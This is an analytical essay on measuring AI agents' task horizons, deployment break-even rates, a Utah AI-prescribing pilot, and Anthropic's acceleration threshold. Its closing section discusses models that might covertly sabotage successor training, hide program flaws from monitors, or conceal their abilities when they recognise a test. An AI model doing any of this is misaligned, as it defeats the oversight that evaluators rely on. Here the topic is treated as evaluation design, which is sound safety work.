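The slope also helps show how much the kind of work matters. The gap between 79% and 25%, for two kinds of work inside one company, is 2.4 units of log-odds. At 0.46 per doubling, making a task 39 times longer would have the same effect, which is like going from minutes to hours. This assumes that the monitoring and coding tasks were of similar length, which they may not have been.

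### Naam's comparison with extrapolated benchmarks

Forecasters often extend METR's trend to predict what AI will soon be able to do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argues that such extrapolations greatly overstate how long a task agents can complete in real research. Naam compares the extrapolations with 80% horizons based on OpenAI's November report and on Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

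METR has not measured every recent model, so the comparison uses estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks. An analyst can estimate a new model's horizon from its ECI score and how scores related to horizons in earlier models.

| Estimate based on benchmarks | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
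|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the matching model | 33 times | 41 times |
| ECI estimate for the leading models on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

Naam estimates 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. Dividing this by 133 and 177 gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 16 minutes calculated above, and nine minutes at Google. If the same internal horizons underlie the first row, the ECI estimates for the matching models are between six and seven hours.

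Google's other reporting fits the view that agents still need a lot of help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans are still involved.

### How much of the gap is real

The factors of 33 and 41 each compare two uncertain estimates, one for tasks like METR's and one for work inside a company. The choice of model also matters, since using the leading models instead of the matching one raises OpenAI's ratio from 33 to 133.

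METR's direct measurements suggest a smaller but still substantial gap. Its 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, is about 1 hour 10 minutes. That is six times Naam's figure for OpenAI in October, when the company's researchers probably had stronger models. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 12 hours, about five times the internal horizon implied by OpenAI's rates. METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times the internal horizon.

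A large ratio of times can also exaggerate the difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly became harder for agents between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 12 minutes to 6.6 hours is a factor of 33, but the part from 12 to 30 minutes might require very little extra ability, which would leave a factor of 13. This correction is tentative because OpenAI's tasks may not follow the same curve.

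Naam lists three objections from critics, including that the ECI may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam replies to both in an addendum, and also criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, outsiders cannot test whether Anthropic is far ahead.

The remaining objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for a bug fix when the fault is in hardware, or for an analysis of data that no longer exist. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but they can still come up in real work.

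Impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon. If 20% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's length groups were impossible, agents would have completed 57.5% of the remaining shorter tasks and 44% of the remaining longer ones in October. The implied 50% horizon would rise from 2 hours 13 minutes to about four hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44 minutes. Both increases are less than threefold, so impossible tasks alone cannot account for a 33-fold gap.

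Mistakes by the classifier would have a similar effect. If it marked one in ten successes as failures and one in ten failures as successes, an agent would need a true success rate of 87.5% to appear to succeed 80% of the time. For rates near 50%, the two kinds of mistake would nearly cancel out. The comparison at 50% is therefore more trustworthy than the one at 80%, even though many users care more about the 80% rate.

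The comparison relies on inexact human times from both METR and OpenAI. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in METR's times could move its horizons by a factor of 2.3, and an error in OpenAI's estimates could also widen or narrow the gap.

The comparison also depends on whose time the estimates describe. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for someone who already knows the code, a task OpenAI puts at two hours might be six hours on METR's scale. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon would then be nearly seven hours, and a working week would be six times as long as that horizon instead of 18 times.

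However, the difference between newcomers and insiders doesn't make real jobs easier. An agent may fail at a real job because it doesn't know about a decision that everyone on the team remembers, whereas a benchmark task puts everything the agent needs in the instructions. Missing context can therefore make the real task harder for the agent, as well as making the two tasks look different in length.

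Task selection could skew the gap in either direction. OpenAI's figures overstate how well agents would do on all its research if researchers avoid giving them work that they expect to go wrong, but understate it if researchers quickly do the easy jobs themselves and hand over the awkward ones. Test designers also select tasks, and Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut work because a program has to score it.

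A tight budget probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices in October, according to The Rundown AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts top researchers' bills at $23,000 a day. A single task may still have run out of time or context.

Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The horizons calculated from OpenAI's rates support this claim for March to October, but only at 80%. At 50%, the internal horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, while METR's recent trend would give 3.8. A company checking whether agents are improving on its own work could therefore get very different answers from the same data, depending on the success rate it chooses.

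Naam is right that people should not treat a horizon extrapolated from benchmarks as the length of job an agent can do reliably at work. The evidence for a gap of exactly 33 or 41 is much weaker. A gap of that size would not contradict METR, which expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

### Unassisted success and usefulness

An agent that rarely finishes a long task alone can still be very useful. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, described by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers show how highly staff value agents rather than how many people agents could replace. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

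By Anthropic's internal measure, Claude led an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Its 26% therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% to determine which company's agents are better.

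In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that the assessment was not a controlled experiment and that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Even if METR is right, agents may have contributed mainly by helping people with parts of the work.

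### Automatic tests and human acceptance

A colleague may reject code that passes automated tests because it is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has. An organisation whose staff must accept an agent's work before using it should therefore expect a drop like the one METR found under holistic scoring, which considers the work as a whole.

The size of the drop matters most for high success rates. Suppose an agent has a four-hour 50% horizon on automatic tests and a slope of 0.6, and reviewers reject a fifth of the work that passes, whatever its length. To have half its work accepted, the agent must pass 62.5% of the automatic tests, so its 50% horizon for accepted work is about 2 hours 13 minutes. It would have no 80% horizon for accepted work, because reviewers would accept only 80% of its work even if it passed every test.

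Epoch AI tested models on its own work, using human acceptance as the standard, and none met it. Models also fell short on the judgement tasks in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America.

Reviewers' standards differ, and some complaints are about taste, so a single reviewer's judgement is a noisier score than a program's. But if the intended use requires a person's approval, the test has to measure approval, even though that takes more reviewers and tasks.

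### Domains and messy work

In METR's 2025 comparison of domains, horizons grew at similar rates but differed in length. A user in another field might therefore learn something about the pace of progress from METR's chart, but not how long a task an agent can complete in that field.

The time a task takes a human may not be a useful way to sort tasks. In their April 2026 study, Mertens and colleagues used thousands of workers' evaluations of labour-market tasks and found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success. If short tasks are nearly as likely to fail as long ones, an organisation can't solve its reliability problem by giving agents only short tasks.

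Horizons are also hard to use when success is only weakly related to task time. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, an agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.2, it is less than a hundredth, so an agent with a four-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of two minutes. Small errors in the success rates could then change either horizon greatly.

Messiness may be one reason time predicts success less well outside software tests. Real jobs are often messier than the messiest tasks in METR's suite, because people change their minds, leave out information or disagree about the goal. OpenAI's delegated tasks probably include many of these difficulties, but their success rates can't show how much each one affects the results.

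### Measured effects and proposed explanations

The differences between tests and use have very uneven evidence behind them.

| Difference | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring and 25% of inference and serving code | Whether the tasks were otherwise similar |
| Domain | METR measured different horizons in different domains | The horizon in a field nobody has tested |
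| Messiness | METR found lower success on messier tasks | How much each messy feature contributes |
| Human acceptance | METR found a substantial drop under holistic scoring | The size of the drop for another organisation's standards |
| Context | METR argues that newcomers need longer than people who know the project | How often missing context makes agents fail |
| Choice of tasks | OpenAI's mix of delegated tasks changed | Whether selection raised or lowered the success rates |

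The effects overlap, so multiplying them together would not correctly convert a benchmark horizon into a horizon for real work. A messy task is often also one that only a person can judge, and missing context can be part of what makes it messy.

A company could use its own jobs to measure some of the effects that graded tests miss. Before an agent starts a job, a newcomer and an experienced employee could each estimate its length. The company could assign agents a random selection of jobs instead of those that staff choose to delegate. Reviewers could then score the results without knowing whether an agent or a person did the work. Giving the agent background documents for a random half of the jobs would show how much missing context contributes to its failures.

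## Deciding where an agent may be used

An organisation that has measured how often an agent succeeds at the organisation's own jobs still has to decide whether that is often enough. For most work, this depends on how much a success saves, how much it costs to check the result, and how much damage an undetected failure does. For a few dangerous abilities, a developer instead restricts a model because it succeeds too often.

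### The break-even success rate

Suppose a task takes $400 of human work. An agent run costs $20, and a review costs $60 and catches 90% of failures. Each failure that gets past the review costs $5,000. A failed attempt saves nothing, whether or not anyone catches it, because a person still has to do the task. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected saving per task is

with review = 400p − 20 − 60 − 0.1 × 5,000 × (1 − p) = 900p − 580

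without review = 400p − 20 − 5,000 × (1 − p) = 5,400p − 5,020

The saving is zero at a success rate of 64% with review and 93% without. In general,

break-even success rate = (c + r + (1 − d)L) / (V + (1 − d)L)

where V is the value of the human work, c the cost of the run, r the cost of the review, d the share of failures it catches, and L the cost of an uncaught failure. Without review, r and d are zero.

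An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would save $140 per task with review and lose $700 per task without it. Review is worthwhile until the success rate reaches 98.7%, when the failures it would catch cost less per task, on average, than the $60 review.

An organisation should compare the break-even rate with the lower confidence bound from its test, not with the observed rate. Seven successes in a row would support a break-even rate of 64%, but a rate of 93% would take 42. Because review lowers the break-even rate, fewer test runs are needed to approve an agent, and review also makes the agent safer to use.

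### Reversibility, checking and severity

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even with review | Break-even without review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 93% |
| Someone can undo most failures, so each costs $500 | 29% | 58% |
| An uncaught failure costs $50,000 | 94% | 99.2% |
| Review costs $200 | 80% | 93% |
| Review catches only half of failures | 89% | 93% |
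| A caught failure still saves half the human work | 56% | 93% |

Making failures reversible lowers the required rate more than anything else in the table. A company can often do this itself, for example by delaying an agent's payments by a day or keeping a copy of every record the agent changes.

The catch rate is the easiest number to get wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and the company expects to save $50 per task because it believes its reviewers catch 90% of failures. If they catch only half, the company loses $550 per task. Reviewers may well miss that many, since Li and colleagues found many failures that neither the agent's reply nor its tool calls revealed. A company can measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the work its reviewers check.

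The calculation is also inadequate when a single loss would be unacceptable. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 uncaught failures do no harm and the other costs $5 million. The average loss is still $5,000, so the break-even rate doesn't change. With review, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would be expected to save $2.75 million over 10,000 tasks. But it would also have about a 5% chance of causing at least one $5 million loss, which could bankrupt a small firm.

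To bring that chance down to 0.1%, the agent would need a success rate of 99.9%, and a test would need almost 3,000 successes in a row to support it. It is usually much easier to make the loss impossible, for instance with a payment limit that the agent cannot change.

Failures can also happen together. An agent that misreads a tax rule will probably misread it on every claim it applies to, so a firm could suffer a year's expected losses in a week.

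### Assigning tasks by difficulty

An agent that isn't worth using for every task may still be worth using for some. The next table shows the expected saving per task with review for agents A and B from the earlier example. It uses the costs above and assumes that half of the organisation's tasks are hard.

| Level | Share of the work | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | $302 | $230 | Agent A |
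| Medium | 30% | $140 | $140 | Either agent |
| Hard | 50% | −$490 | −$220 | A person |

Agent B succeeds on 62% of this work overall, just below break-even, so using it for every task would lose an average of $22 per task. Agent A would lose $143. If the organisation gives the easy tasks to A, the medium ones to either agent and the hard ones to people, it saves an average of $102 per task across all tasks. This assumes that someone can judge a task's difficulty beforehand and that a failure costs the same at every level. Failures on hard tasks often cost more, which would strengthen the case for leaving those to people.

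The agent's price hardly matters here. Each extra percentage point of success is worth $9 with review and $54 without. An agent at half the price saves $10 per task, but a success rate about one point lower cancels that saving. A cheap agent makes sense where it is almost as good as an expensive one, or where failures cost little.

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often a cheap agent succeeds as tasks get longer. They collected 753 tasks that take people up to an hour, 354 in web research and 399 in coding. Their agents used four sizes of the Qwen3 language model, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model cost about 5 cents per million tokens and the largest 36 cents.

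The smallest agent passed about 76% of research tasks and 87% of coding tasks that take a person six seconds or less, but only 3% and 4% of those that take 12.5 minutes to an hour. Compared with the largest agent, it passed 87% as many research tasks and 92% as many coding tasks in the shortest group, but only 25% and 17% as many in the longest. Moving up a size made little difference on the shortest tasks but a large one on the longest. The larger agents did not save enough tokens on long tasks to offset their higher price.

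Alazraki and colleagues then built a system that chooses an agent for each task by auction. Each agent bids by writing a short plan. The system estimates the cost from the agent's price and the length of its plan. It estimates the value from a statistical measure of how much information the plan contains and from scores that all four agents give it. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Any cheaper agent can then study winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and submit a better bid. The final winner carries out its plan.

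| Human time | Research, largest agent | Research, auction | Coding, largest agent | Coding, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | 87.5% | 91.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 6 to 30 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| 30 seconds to 2.5 minutes | 68.8% | 73.5% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| 2.5 to 12.5 minutes | 32.9% | 37.1% | 27.2% | 30.4% |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes | 12.5% | 16.3% | 22.8% | 26.1% |
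| All tasks | 63.8% | 67.3% | 58.4% | 61.1% |

The auction did slightly better than the largest agent in every group and cost 35% less overall. It used the largest agent for about half as many tasks.

Choosing an agent from the task description alone worked less well. One such system passed 6.3% of the longest coding tasks, compared with 22.8% for the largest agent, because it sent too many of them to cheap agents. Another system ran one agent after another until a checking model accepted an answer. It passed 10.1% of those tasks and cost more than using the largest agent every time, partly because the checking model was bad at judging long, complicated work, which supports the earlier warning about catch rates.

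Some of the auction's gains are very small. In the longest research group, which has only 32 tasks, its lead is about one more task passed. The type of task also changes with length. The shortest coding tasks are multiple-choice questions and the longest are hard programming puzzles, so length may not be the only reason the small agents fell behind. All four models are also small by 2026 standards, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how current leading agents would perform.

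The auction also has no way to refuse a task or pass it to a person. On the longest coding tasks it succeeded 26% of the time, a rate that would lose $345 per task at the costs in the example. An organisation could set a minimum capability for each difficulty level and hold the auction only among agents that meet it.

### Staged permission in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to new patients. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physicians check its decisions in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

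| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The short list limits how much harm a mistake can do. For example, it leaves out isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it. The required success rate is therefore lower than for most prescribing, which makes acne a sensible place to start.

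The break-even formula can describe how the review changes from stage to stage. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may already have started the treatment, so a caught failure still does some harm. In the third, nobody looks at most prescriptions. Suppose physicians check 20 a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong. They would have an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one in any week, and would wait about five weeks on average for the first.

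If physicians rejected none of the first 100 prescriptions, they could be 95% confident that they would accept more than 97% of similar ones. If they rejected none of the first 500, that share would rise to 99.4%. These records would be good evidence against common mistakes but weak evidence against rare ones. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500.

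Even a perfect record would show only that physicians found the prescriptions acceptable. A physician who sees the system's recommendation first may agree with it too easily, so a fairer test would have the physician decide before seeing it. The record wouldn't show whether patients got better or how the system would do with other conditions. The first patients may also have simpler cases than later ones.

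The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a 12-month contract with the state's licensing division and the company. It relaxes certain rules only for the services described in the company's proposal. The state expressly does not endorse the technology. The company must have the expertise to run it responsibly, follow an agreed safety protocol and keep a plan for monitoring risks. It must also share data for outside validation, without identifying individual patients.

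The company's terms of service cannot exclude its liability for harm caused by the system. Because it may have to pay for uncaught failures, it has a financial reason to set a high floor of its own. But it also has a strong incentive to reach the later stages. According to Bruce, the service starts at $4.99 a month, and a physician's review of every prescription could easily cost more than that.

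A regulator could turn patient counts into a minimum success rate by adding a limit on rejections. For example, it could require 95% confidence that physicians would reject fewer than 1% of prescriptions. The first 500 patients would be enough to show this only if physicians rejected at most one prescription. A separate, stricter limit could apply to dangerous errors, since a missed allergy should count for more than a slightly unsuitable cream.

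### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) includes a danger threshold for AI that automates research, including AI research. Anthropic is concerned that such a system could bring on every other danger very quickly.

A model can meet the threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or it could cause "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

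- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes largely from automated research rather than from more staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

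Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

This requires far more than doubling the speed of researchers. If computing power still grows threefold, efficiency has to improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three successive threefold gains instead of the usual one a year, so efficiency has to improve three times as fast.

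Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to include the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments doesn't change, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times as much labour, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

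Under the same model, doubling researchers' speed would make efficiency improve only 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. An agent could therefore be extremely useful to every researcher at Anthropic and still leave the company well short of the threshold.

For this threshold, Anthropic mostly plans stronger safeguards rather than a ban on using the model. These include ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, regular checks of its models' behavior, and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic also recommends that every developer make a strong case that its models will not cause catastrophic harm, but says it cannot commit unconditionally to meeting that standard on its own.

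### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of Anthropic's risk report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

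METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff members. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. That figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

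The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of two, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Under the rule for danger thresholds, Anthropic should therefore act as though it may have.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it, and quotes a financial filing in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

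The estimate has several weaknesses. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress and weaken the case for a doubling. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

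Lewis's objection to measures of general capability also applies here, because the policy depends on whether a rate has doubled. If points near the top of the index are easier to gain than points lower down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

Two of Anthropic's own measures show very different gaps between the same two models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares an unreleased model, Model 2, with Claude Mythos 5. On a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On the capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may have been built for internal research and given fewer general skills. If so, a general index could miss progress in the ability that the threshold is about.

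Outsiders who test only released models could also miss it. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models are compatible with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The scores no longer fit that pattern once the internal models are added.

Test scores can show that progress has sped up, but not why. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this themselves.

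Staff surveys can't fill the gap. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's own tenfold estimate. But in a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

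### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work, for example by secretly influencing how the company trains their successors. When that risk first becomes plausible, the policy allows the safety case to rely heavily on what the models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows this approach, and its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

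In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

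Graded tasks are well suited to testing the argument that a model is safe to use because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Evaluators could ask the model to hide a flaw in a program without a monitor noticing, starting with short programs and weak monitors. If the model failed nearly all the easiest tasks, even with the best scaffold the evaluators could build, it would be unlikely to manage long, complicated sabotage. If it passed the easy levels but failed the hard ones, the results would give some idea of how far it was from being capable of such sabotage.

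Such tests cannot show whether a model would attempt sabotage, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report, and adds that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes or that their abilities may change suddenly.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also stops holding as models improve. If a model can carry out covert tasks an eighth as long as those that would be dangerous, it is three doublings away from the dangerous length. It would get there in about 11 months if this ability grew as fast as METR's time horizons have recently. A developer that relies on such an argument has to repeat the tests often and have working safeguards ready before models become capable enough to require them.
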